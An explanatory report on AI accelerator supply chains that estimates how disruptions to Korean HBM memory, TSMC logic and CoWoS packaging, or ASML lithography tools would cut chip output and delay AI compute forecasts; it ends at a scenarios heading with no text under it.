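# Memory, packaging and lithography chokepoints as partial supply shocks in AI compute forecasts

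## How AI accelerators are made and who makes the parts

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip package built to train and run AI models. Making one takes several companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, produces nearly all the processors. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the chips' finest layers. All of these firms buy gases and chemicals from a small number of specialist producers.

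Anyone who forecasts AI progress needs to estimate how many accelerators the world will have in each coming year. A war over Taiwan is the obvious threat to that estimate, but smaller events, such as a strike at a Korean memory plant, a fire at a packaging line or an export ban on one gas, could also remove some chips from the supply for some months. Estimating how many requires some knowledge of the order in which the parts come together, how long each stage takes, and who could replace a supplier that stopped.

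### From wafer to server

Nvidia's B200, which the company sold in volume during 2025, is a good example of an AI accelerator. Its processor starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, in a TSMC chip factory, or fab. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer, projecting each pattern onto the wafer with light. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which works with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and needs machines that only ASML sells. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in such a machine, and an advanced wafer needs many passes.

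The finished wafer is then tested and cut into dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. Dies that do the calculating are called logic dies, to distinguish them from memory. A wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies, but many others fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that yield, the share of dies that work, is usually 50 to 85 percent on advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get larger, and accelerator dies are very large. A B200 accelerator needs two working logic dies.

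Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the accelerator's other main component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A processor can work only as fast as data reach it, and commodity DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers, is too slow for an accelerator. HBM is faster because it stacks DRAM dies and connects them vertically through the silicon. It also moves more data for less power than other memory types, according to Micron's *2025 10-K* (2025), the annual report of the one large American memory maker. Micron's stack of eight dies holds 24 gigabytes. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes, so it needs eight stacks of that size, or 64 DRAM dies, to supply its two logic dies. The related B300 carries 288 gigabytes, and the older H100 carries 80.

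TSMC combines the logic dies and HBM stacks in a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and mounts the result on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to everything outside it. The HBM must be available before this process starts. The process is also hard to undo, so when a package fails, its logic dies and memory are scrapped too. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages survive in the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the more complex version that the B200 uses.

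After final testing, server builders mount the accelerators on boards, add ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and ship the racks to a data centre. Epoch's component estimates cover only the chip package. Within the package, memory costs the most. In 2025 the chips of the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about $52 billion of components, including $31.5 billion of HBM, $8.3 billion of CoWoS and $7 billion of logic.

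### How long each stage takes

A stoppage at one factory reduces accelerator shipments only after a delay, because chips that have already left that factory continue through production. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. HBM must arrive by the time packaging begins, so the lag for HBM is also at least 8 weeks.

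These are typical values with wide ranges, and they depend on when counting starts. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic instead of 16, because there it counts from the completed wafer. Testing and cutting then take 1 to 4 weeks, and packaging, assembly and final test take about 8 more. The 16-week figure seems to include some time when the wafer is still in the fab. The better figure for a forecast therefore depends on the event. For estimating when shipments fall, 16 weeks is the better guess if a power cut ruins half-finished wafers, and 10 weeks if a port closure strands finished ones.

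Epoch's 8-week lag for HBM, with a range up to 16 weeks, starts when a stack enters the packaging line. A fab processes the stack's DRAM wafers well before then, so a halt at a DRAM fab should take longer than 8 weeks to affect accelerator shipments. A halt that blocks finished stacks from leaving Korea would take about 8 weeks.

### Who supplies each stage

Production is extremely concentrated in the early stages and less so towards the end. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced logic capacity at 90 percent, with a range of 85 to 95, and says virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS packaging. For memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three firms with measurable HBM revenue.

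| Stage | Main suppliers and share | Where they make it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only seller | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% of capacity in 2025 | Mainly Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 (rounded) | South Korea; for Micron, Japan and Taiwan |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, for virtually all high-end accelerators | Mainly Taiwan |
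| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron and others | Japan, Taiwan |
| Final testing | TSMC and contract test firms such as KYEC | Mainly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Taiwan, Mexico, the US and elsewhere |

The HBM row needs the most care because firms' shares change quickly. SK Hynix had 64 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 50 percent a year later, while Samsung's share rose from 15 to 33 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, not company reports. Samsung gained share partly because SK Hynix was late with HBM4, the newest generation, and moved some capacity to commodity DRAM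 while it waited for customers' approval.

The two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, together had 79 percent of HBM revenue in mid-2025 and 83 percent in mid-2026, a much steadier figure than either firm's share. A forecaster estimating the effect of a strike at one company needs that company's latest share, but for a shock that hits the whole country, a somewhat older Korean total will do. The spread of sites within Korea also gives little protection, because the export data that Bernstein used come from three adjoining provinces. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, and SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi.

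Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but does not make its HBM in the United States, so it is not an American reserve supply. Fortune (2025) reported that Micron designs the memory in the United States, fabricates it in Japan, and packages and tests it in Taiwan. The company's annual report is consistent with this. It lists assembly and test sites in Taiwan but only research and wafer fabrication in Japan, and mentions work to modernise HBM production capacity in Taiwan. Micron's HBM is the only supply that a disaster in Korea would spare, but a disaster in Taiwan would cut off much of it.

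Micron is slowly spreading out its plants. Its new HBM packaging plant in Singapore is due to open in 2026 and add meaningful capacity from 2027, according to an announcement published by the Singapore Economic Development Board. TrendForce's *Inside Micron's $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026) gives the same 2027 date and puts HBM shipments from an expanded site in Hiroshima around 2028, which Micron has not confirmed. It places HBM packaging in the United States only after Micron completes its second Idaho fab, where wafer production should begin in late 2028. Forecasts for 2027 should assume that most of Micron's HBM still depends on Taiwan.

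Commodity DRAM matters here because the same firms make it and can switch some capacity between the two products, as SK Hynix did. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the combined share of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron at more than 90 percent of DRAM production. Their share by revenue has slipped a little below that, according to Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026, given by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*: Samsung 38 percent, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21, and the Chinese firm CXMT 9. But new entrants cannot fill a sudden gap, because a new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and, as CSIS notes, typically takes several years to start up.

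Everything in the table depends on suppliers of silicon wafers, gases, light-sensitive chemicals and metals. Micron tells its investors that it generally has several sources for its materials, but that some come from a single supplier and that certain materials were in short supply when it wrote.

### New chips, installed compute and timeline models

Factory output is a flow, measured in accelerators per quarter or year. It adds to the stock of installed compute, which is the total capacity of all accelerators in use, whenever they were made. AI developers train and run their models on the whole stock, so a shortfall in a year's new chips reduces the compute they can use by a smaller percentage.

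A disruption to chip production cuts installed compute by a smaller percentage than it cuts that year's output. As a hypothetical example, suppose the world starts a year with 10 gigawatts of chips, meaning enough accelerators to fill data centres that draw 10 gigawatts of power. Factories would normally add another 10 gigawatts that year, and nobody retires old chips. If a disruption removes a tenth of the year's output, installed compute ends the year at 19 gigawatts instead of 20, a loss of 5 percent. If factories would normally have added 30 gigawatts, the same one-tenth cut in output leaves 37 gigawatts instead of 40, a loss of 7.5 percent. The loss is larger when growth is faster because that year's chips make up more of the total.

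A timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability, such as doing a researcher's job. It usually assumes a quantity of compute for each future year and combines this with assumptions about better algorithms to produce a date or a range of dates. The compute curve tends to be smooth. A supply disruption lowers it by an amount that depends on whether the model's compute input is the flow (each year's output) or the stock (installed compute). In the first example above, subtracting 10 percent from installed compute because factories lost 10 percent of a year's output would overstate the loss by a factor of two.

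### Describing a partial supply shock

A partial supply shock temporarily reduces accelerator output or slows its growth, but is less severe than the loss of Taiwan's chip industry.

The share of output lost is the fraction of accelerators that would have been made but now will not be. It can be smaller than the affected supplier's market share. If a plant that makes a fifth of the world's supply of some part shuts down, accelerator output falls by at most 20 percent. The loss is smaller if other plants can make more of the part, and it may be zero if the part is not the limiting part, the one whose supply currently sets how many accelerators can be made.

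A loss of supply is felt after the production lag plus the time it takes to use up the parts and finished chips already held downstream. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at cost, in late January 2026. Epoch AI attributes about $2.45 billion of this to H200 chips that Nvidia probably meant for Chinese buyers and could not yet export. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the finished goods were data-centre GPUs, about $4.2 billion would remain after subtracting those H200s. Nvidia's chips used $13.4 billion of components in the last quarter of 2025, so the remaining stock would have covered roughly four weeks.

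Duration is how long output stays below its normal path, measured from when shipments fall. It can easily outlast the event that caused the drop, because a restarted plant still has to refill the later production stages. Factories also cannot readily make up the loss by working longer hours. Micron, for example, already runs its plants around the clock, seven days a week, and generally uses all of its capacity.

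The size of the loss is the plant's share of supply multiplied by the length of the outage. If the plant with a fifth of the supply makes the limiting part, nobody else can fill in, and output stays down for 13 weeks, the loss is 20 percent of a quarter's output, or 5 percent of annual output. If installed compute would otherwise have doubled that year, it ends the year about 2.5 percent lower than it would have been. The lag between a stoppage and its effect on shipments determines which year takes the loss. If a logic fab with a 16-week lag stops in November, the stoppage mostly affects shipments in the following year.

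A supply shock can also slow growth without reducing current output. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines tomorrow, existing fabs would keep running on the machines they have, but some planned capacity would never open. Measuring the loss against planned output rather than current output makes this case comparable with a factory fire.

Putting a shock into a forecast then takes six steps.

1. Find the limiting part for the period in question.
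2. Estimate the three numbers for each disruption worth considering: Korean memory, advanced packaging, EUV tools and their servicing, and materials or energy.
3. Check the estimates against disruptions that have already happened, including Japan's export controls of 2019, the neon shortage of 2022 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.
4. Allow for price rationing, in which scarce supply goes to those who pay most and other users cut back first. AI companies may recover part of the loss this way at the expense of people buying phones and PCs.
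5. Convert the accelerators still missing into lower installed compute, and that into months of delay.
6. Decide whether delays of that size, weighted by how likely they are, deserve a separate place in a timeline model that already allows for the loss of Taiwan.

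## Finding which part limits output

A disruption at a supplier reduces global accelerator output only if accelerator makers were already short of that supplier's part, or if the disruption is big enough to make them short. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many accelerators each part could support without the disruption, and which part would run out first.

### The fixed-recipe rule

The simplest method is to treat an accelerator as a recipe with fixed quantities. Every unit needs a set amount of logic, HBM and packaging, and spare logic cannot stand in for missing memory. Output is then the smallest of three numbers:

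output = min(logic supply ÷ logic per chip, HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip, packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

Suppose an accelerator needs two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM, like Nvidia's B300. In one quarter, using invented supply figures, the fabs deliver 2.6 million working dies, the memory makers deliver 288 million gigabytes of HBM, and the packaging lines have room for 1.15 million packages. That is enough logic for 1.3 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.15 million and enough HBM for 1 million, so the industry makes 1 million and HBM is the limiting part.

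If 10 percent of the HBM disappears, output falls 10 percent, to 900,000. If 10 percent of the packaging capacity disappears, the lines can still handle 1.035 million packages, more than the HBM can fill, so output does not change. Output starts to fall once about 13 percent of packaging capacity is lost, and a 20 percent cut would lower it by 8 percent. In general, if a part could support m times normal output, losing a fraction s of it reduces output by a fraction 1 − m(1 − s), or not at all if that number is negative.

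This also means that losses of different parts do not add together. If a strike cut HBM supply by 10 percent in the same quarter that a fire cut packaging capacity by 20 percent, output would fall by 10 percent, because the remaining packaging capacity could still handle all the remaining HBM.

Other inputs, such as substrates, can be added to the formula and sometimes should be. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the Taiwanese firm Kinsus would increase its dedicated substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, with the extra capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. Buyers rarely make such commitments for parts they expect to be plentiful, so Nvidia may expect substrates to be scarce.

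Demand can also limit output, in which case a small supply shock has no effect. That was clearly not the case in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling in the next year, while the company expected only about 70 percent growth because of limited supply. Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, which still leaves a large gap.

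### How Epoch AI estimates the use of each part

No company publishes the numbers that go into the formula. Epoch AI has made the most thorough public estimate, working out in three steps how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS capacity went into the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Epoch AI starts by estimating how many chips of each type the companies produced. The companies report revenue, not chip counts, so Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices, then adds chips that the companies made but had not sold. When the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that amount by the H20's estimated production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Outside reports gave the same range, which is some support for the cost estimates.

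The next step converts chips into parts, allowing for the ones that fail:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that survive)
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that survive)
- HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that survive

By these formulas, 100,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes of HBM each contain 28.8 million gigabytes, but making them uses 30.3 million if 5 percent of packages fail.

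Finally, Epoch AI compares this use with total supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, then scales up the result to include other manufacturers. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers at roughly $20,000 each, which implies about 400,000 wafers from TSMC and 445,000 worldwide. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates between analysts' year-end estimates, which rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM, it uses the market's value, which was $35 billion in 2025.

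Nearly every input is a guess within a range, so Epoch AI gives each one a triangular distribution, defined by a low, a most likely and a high value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, the simulation picks a random value for every input and calculates the shares. Epoch AI publishes the median result and the interval that contains 90 percent of the results.

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory, not logic, were the main limits on accelerator production that year. A 2026 revision changed the shares slightly, to about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of logic.

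The revision is more useful for the quarterly figures that came with it, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The annual totals hide a change of limiting part during 2025:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity over the year, so packaging became easier to get. Memory became harder to get because new accelerators carried much more of it. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the HBM market only doubled.

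### Weak points in the estimates

Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue, which is hardest when a company is selling two generations at once. It also estimates die sizes, yields and packages per wafer, and an error in any of these carries through to the shares. Its results are mostly close to outside estimates. For AMD's use of CoWoS wafers in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 and JP Morgan estimates 52,000. The gap is wider for Google, at 81,000 against 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other customers.

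Epoch AI leaves out the stocks of parts held for Google and Amazon. Outside partners handle manufacturing for both companies, so these stocks do not appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets. Epoch AI thinks it has probably underestimated how much HBM the two companies used.

A more basic problem with using these shares to find the limiting part is that they measure who bought a part, not whether it was scarce. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, the four designers bought only 64 percent of HBM, which looks like a lot of slack, but Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Once the controls applied, much of that supply became available to American buyers.

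AI chips took only a tenth of logic capacity, but phones, PCs and networking equipment kept the fabs busy. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer" constraint because AI companies could get more of it by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories.

A high share can mislead in the other direction. The 97 percent share for HBM in late 2025 includes memory that Nvidia still held at the end of its financial year. Epoch AI warns that the figure depends heavily on how it assigns this stock to quarters, and is more confident in the annual totals.

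Because of these problems, the shares need checking against what buyers and sellers do. The evidence on memory is strong. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, and in August 2026 Nvidia named memory as its biggest supply constraint. Statements that a part is "sold out" or "tight" are weaker evidence. Buyers order parts for the accelerators they would like to make, so several parts can be sold out when only one limits production.

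### A recipe for one gigawatt

Epoch AI's figures end with 2025, and the next generation of chips needs different quantities. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, gives a recipe for Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in volume in the third quarter of that year. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, says that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about:

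- 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic
- 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic
- 170,000 wafers of DRAM

Together these need roughly 2 million EUV passes. Patel gave these numbers in conversation without deriving them, so they are best treated as accurate to one significant figure. The DRAM figure may also include some commodity DRAM for the servers, which would make it an upper bound for HBM.

The recipe lets a forecaster convert lost wafers into lost compute. If memory is the limiting part, a fab accident that destroys 17,000 DRAM wafers meant for Rubin reduces compute by about a tenth of a gigawatt. If 3-nanometre logic is the limiting part, losing 5,500 logic wafers has the same effect.

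Logic could also become scarce quickly. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.9 to 2.1 million a year, and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Patel expected data-centre builders to add about 20 gigawatts in the United States in 2026. If all 20 gigawatts had been Rubin, the chips would have needed 1.1 million 3-nanometre wafers, or 52 to 57 percent of a year's capacity at that rate. Most accelerators sold in 2025 used the older 5-nanometre family, and the four designers' share of both processes together was only about a tenth. The share in 2027 will depend on how fast TSMC adds capacity, but the 2025 figure is not a sound basis for forecasting it.

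### How the limit has moved

Patel thinks the limit moves towards whatever takes longest to expand. In this account, the shortage was first in CoWoS, then in power and data centres, and is now in logic and memory. Packaging lines and data centres are relatively quick to build. Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months, whereas a fab takes two to three years. For a while, chipmakers could also move capacity from phones and PCs to AI, but Patel argues that little capacity is left to move now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Patel expects EUV machines to be the limit by 2028 or 2029, because ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030.

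Epoch AI identifies memory as the limit in 2025, while Patel identifies power. Both are probably right, because they are measuring different things. Epoch AI looks only at the parts inside the chip package, so it can identify what limited the number of chips made. Power and data centres limit the number of chips switched on. The difference matters for a forecast of usable compute, because if finished chips are already waiting for somewhere to run, a short interruption in chip production may not delay anything.

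| Period | Likely limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | CoWoS | Epoch AI: four designers used 98–99% of supply |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM for making chips; power and data centres for running them | Epoch AI; Patel |
| 2026 | Memory, with 3 nm logic and CoWoS close behind | Nvidia's statements in Martin; reports from TSMC's suppliers and customers |
| 2027 | Memory, with growing pressure on 3 nm logic | Epoch AI's expectation |
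| 2028 or 2029 onwards | EUV machines | Patel's forecast |

I put much less weight on the last two rows than on the first two. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, points out that people have repeatedly named a limit on AI compute that builders then got around, for instance by installing gas turbines on site when the electricity grid could not supply a data centre. Dylan Patel replies that chip factories offer fewer ways around a shortage, which seems right for the next two years but less certain after that.

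The 2026 row is also difficult because the parts seem to be close to balanced. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all still in short supply, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. So the slack in packaging that Epoch AI found in late 2025 may be gone. When every part has only a few percent to spare, a serious disruption to any of them reduces output, and identifying the exact limiting part matters less.

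### Does the fixed recipe hold in practice?

The formula assumes that makers cannot substitute one input for another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can do this. At an elasticity of zero, firms must use inputs in fixed proportions. At higher values, they can make up more of a shortfall in one input with others.

The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan were a good test because they cut off supplies suddenly and for reasons unrelated to demand. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points in a month and took until July to return to trend. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used US Census Bureau data to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which rely heavily on parts from Japan. The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports, without a lag.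 They also used fewer parts from everywhere else, almost in proportion, as they would if production followed a fixed recipe. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between materials, and 0.03 between materials and the firm's own labour and capital. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62, but still low.

To see what such values imply for accelerators, take a standard formula for output with partial substitution, with every quantity measured relative to normal:

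output = (w × HBM^r + (1 − w) × other parts^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

This example uses HBM's 2025 share of component costs, 0.6, as its weight w and keeps the other parts unchanged. A 10 percent cut in HBM then lowers output by 6.6 percent if the elasticity is 0.2 and by 6.3 percent if it is 0.5, compared with 10 percent under the fixed recipe. Cost shares probably understate the importance of a part in short supply, so the actual drop is likely to be closer to 10 percent.

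In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2020), Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues studied the same earthquake using records of who supplied whom for about half of all Japanese firms. Over the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms whose suppliers were in the disaster area, and 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers. They found more substitution than Boehm and colleagues did. Their estimates suggest that firms could, to a modest degree, replace one supplier's goods with another's over the year, but not with more labour or capital. In an early version of the paper, they also found that firms with trading partners in the affected areas tended to start dealing with new ones.

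Part of the difference is time. Boehm and colleagues studied the first months after a shock, when a firm has to work with its existing suppliers, and they caution that an elasticity always depends on the time horizon. The kind of input also matters. Barrot and Sauvagnat, cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that shocks to American suppliers spread to a customer's other suppliers only when the inputs were specialised and hard to replace. HBM and CoWoS are among the most specialised inputs. Accelerator designers have to test and approve each maker's HBM before using it, and TSMC packages nearly all high-end accelerators.

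Neither earthquake study specifically covers accelerator makers, so applying their findings here is an argument by analogy. The analogy supports using the fixed recipe for disruptions that last up to two or three quarters, and treating its estimate of lost output as an upper bound for longer ones. Given a year or more, designers can change the recipe. For example, they could put less memory on each chip, which would keep up the number of chips but make each one less useful.

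### Using last year's limit for next year's shock

The most common mistake is to identify the limiting part from the latest data and assume it will still limit output when a later disruption occurs. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 wanted to know what would happen if TSMC lost 10 percent of its CoWoS capacity at the end of that year. The four designers used 99 percent of that capacity in the first quarter, which would imply a loss of about 9 percent of accelerators. By the last quarter they were using only 84 percent, so if the rest was idle, the same disruption would not have reduced accelerator output.

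Extending the earlier example shows how the mistake can also hide a serious risk. All the numbers are hypothetical. Capacity is the number of accelerators each part could support, and the last two columns give the output lost if a disruption removes 10 percent of that part's supply.

| Part | Capacity, year 1 | Growth | Capacity, year 2 | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
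| Logic | 1.30m | 30% | 1.69m | 0% | 10% |
| HBM | 1.00m | 80% | 1.80m | 10% | 4% |
| Packaging | 1.15m | 50% | 1.73m | 0% | 8% |

Logic becomes the limiting part in year 2 because it grew most slowly. A forecaster still using year 1 data would estimate more than twice the actual output loss from a memory shortage and no loss from a logic shortage.

This error is fairly easy to spot in a published forecast. A forecaster may name the same limiting part for every year up to 2030, multiply a shock in 2027 by a share measured in 2025, or argue that logic is safe because AI uses only a tenth of it. Sometimes the outdated number is the amount of a part per chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so a forecaster who used the older figure would overestimate by a factor of 3.6 how many B300s the same memory could support.

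The remedy is to calculate each term of the formula for the quarter in which the factories would have used the lost part, with that quarter's supply and that generation's recipe. Often the terms will be too close to show which part is the limit, and it is then better to assign probabilities than to choose one part. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 60 percent chance that memory will limit output in 2027, and a 40 percent chance that another part will, with at least 10 percent of the HBM left over. A disruption that removes 10 percent of HBM would then reduce expected output by 6 percent for as long as it lasts. If less than 10 percent of the HBM were left over in the second case, the expected loss would be between 6 and 10 percent.

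## Estimating the loss from a disruption to Korean memory makers

Memory probably limited accelerator output in 2026 and will probably limit it in 2027, so a loss of HBM should cut accelerator output by about the same percentage. Samsung and SK Hynix make about four-fifths of all HBM, so a stoppage at even one of them would matter. It is harder to estimate how much of the gap other makers could fill and how far accelerator designers could stretch the remaining HBM.

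### Why commodity DRAM cannot replace HBM

An accelerator moves data between its memory and its processor, and all of it has to cross the edge of the logic die. That edge is short because the largest die a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Designers often place HBM along the left and right sides and use the top and bottom for links to other chips. Memory bandwidth therefore depends on how much data the memory can move through each millimetre of edge.

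In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says a stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Rubin, takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of chip edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second. That gives about 2.5 terabytes a second per stack. DDR5, the commodity DRAM in current servers, fits 64 to 128 data lines into the same space, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second. That gives 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, a fortieth to a twentieth of HBM4's bandwidth.

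An accelerator with DDR5 in place of HBM would have plenty of memory capacity, but its processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Nvidia also couldn't make the swap quickly, because the memory connections are part of the logic die and changing them means designing a new chip. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that slower memory might be good enough for AI agents that work unattended for hours. Dylan Patel doubted it, because AI companies could already sell slow, much cheaper versions of their models but don't, since customers aren't interested. That argument holds while customers can get fast chips, but after a year without Korean HBM, some of them might settle for slow ones.

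HBM also uses far more factory capacity. A wafer of HBM holds three to four times fewer bits than a wafer of commodity DRAM. Combining that ratio with sales figures gives a rough idea of how many of the world's DRAM wafers go into HBM:

- Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 put the two Korean firms' HBM sales at $16.3 billion. Adding a fifth of the market for Micron makes about $20 billion.
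- All DRAM sales that quarter came to $193 billion, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. HBM was therefore a little over a tenth of revenue.
- HBM sold for about $1.74 per gigabit on average in 2026, and DRAM as a whole for $1.90 in the third quarter. At such similar prices, HBM was also a little over a tenth of the bits.
- If each HBM bit needs three to four times as much wafer, HBM took roughly 30 percent of DRAM wafers.

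The estimate mixes a yearly price with a quarterly one, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. It still shows that most DRAM wafers go into products other than HBM, and that memory makers could in principle switch many of them to HBM.

Memory makers could not add HBM output quickly, because HBM needs its own die design and its own lines for connecting, stacking and testing the dies, and each customer has to approve the result. SK Hynix's volume production of HBM4 slipped to the third quarter of 2026 because of trouble with the timing of its data signals, according to TrendForce.

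The makers' HBM4 also differs in the base die, the bottom layer of the stack, which handles the signals. Samsung makes its base dies in its own 4-nanometre process. SK Hynix made its own up to the previous generation but now buys them from TSMC (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). A disaster in Taiwan would therefore reduce SK Hynix's HBM4 output as well as Micron's.

### How short memory was in late 2026

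SK Hynix told investors on 28 October 2026 that it had effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it will make through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. But signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the claim depends on purchases that customers are still negotiating. The company also said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

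Samsung similarly said the next day that it had sold all of its 2027 HBM and that customers were still asking for more (권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*). Samsung expects the shortage to last into 2028, citing market research firms. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030 (Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

Both companies benefit when buyers believe that memory will stay scarce, and their forecasts have changed a lot. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* reported in autumn 2025 that SK Hynix expected the HBM shortage to last only through 2027. The sales data are more convincing. Counterpoint's figures, in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), show DRAM revenue up 369 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments measured in bits grew only about 4 percent. At the higher prices this implies, memory makers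 would have had every reason to run any idle lines.

Investors were less sure that demand would hold up. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly on fears that AI companies would slow their spending. If spending slowed, HBM might no longer be the limiting component, and a Korean disruption would do less damage.

New factories will not help much before 2028, because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and new ones are slow to start up. SK Hynix spent two years constructing its M15X plant in Cheongju and began installing equipment in October 2025. It started HBM production there in 2026 and expected to reach full capacity at the end of that year, about three years after construction began.

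According to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026), Samsung says that even a large rise in the industry's spending in 2027 would add little to output in 2028. It adds that the next two HBM generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and more metal layers, so each wafer will yield fewer dies. SK Hynix is building the shells of its next fabs, at Yongin and Cheongju, early, but plans to open the cleanrooms in stages as demand requires. An empty shell could shorten the wait for a replacement after a fire, though the tools would still have to arrive. For a shock in 2027, a forecaster should assume that no memory maker will have a spare fab.

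### Three illustrative scenarios

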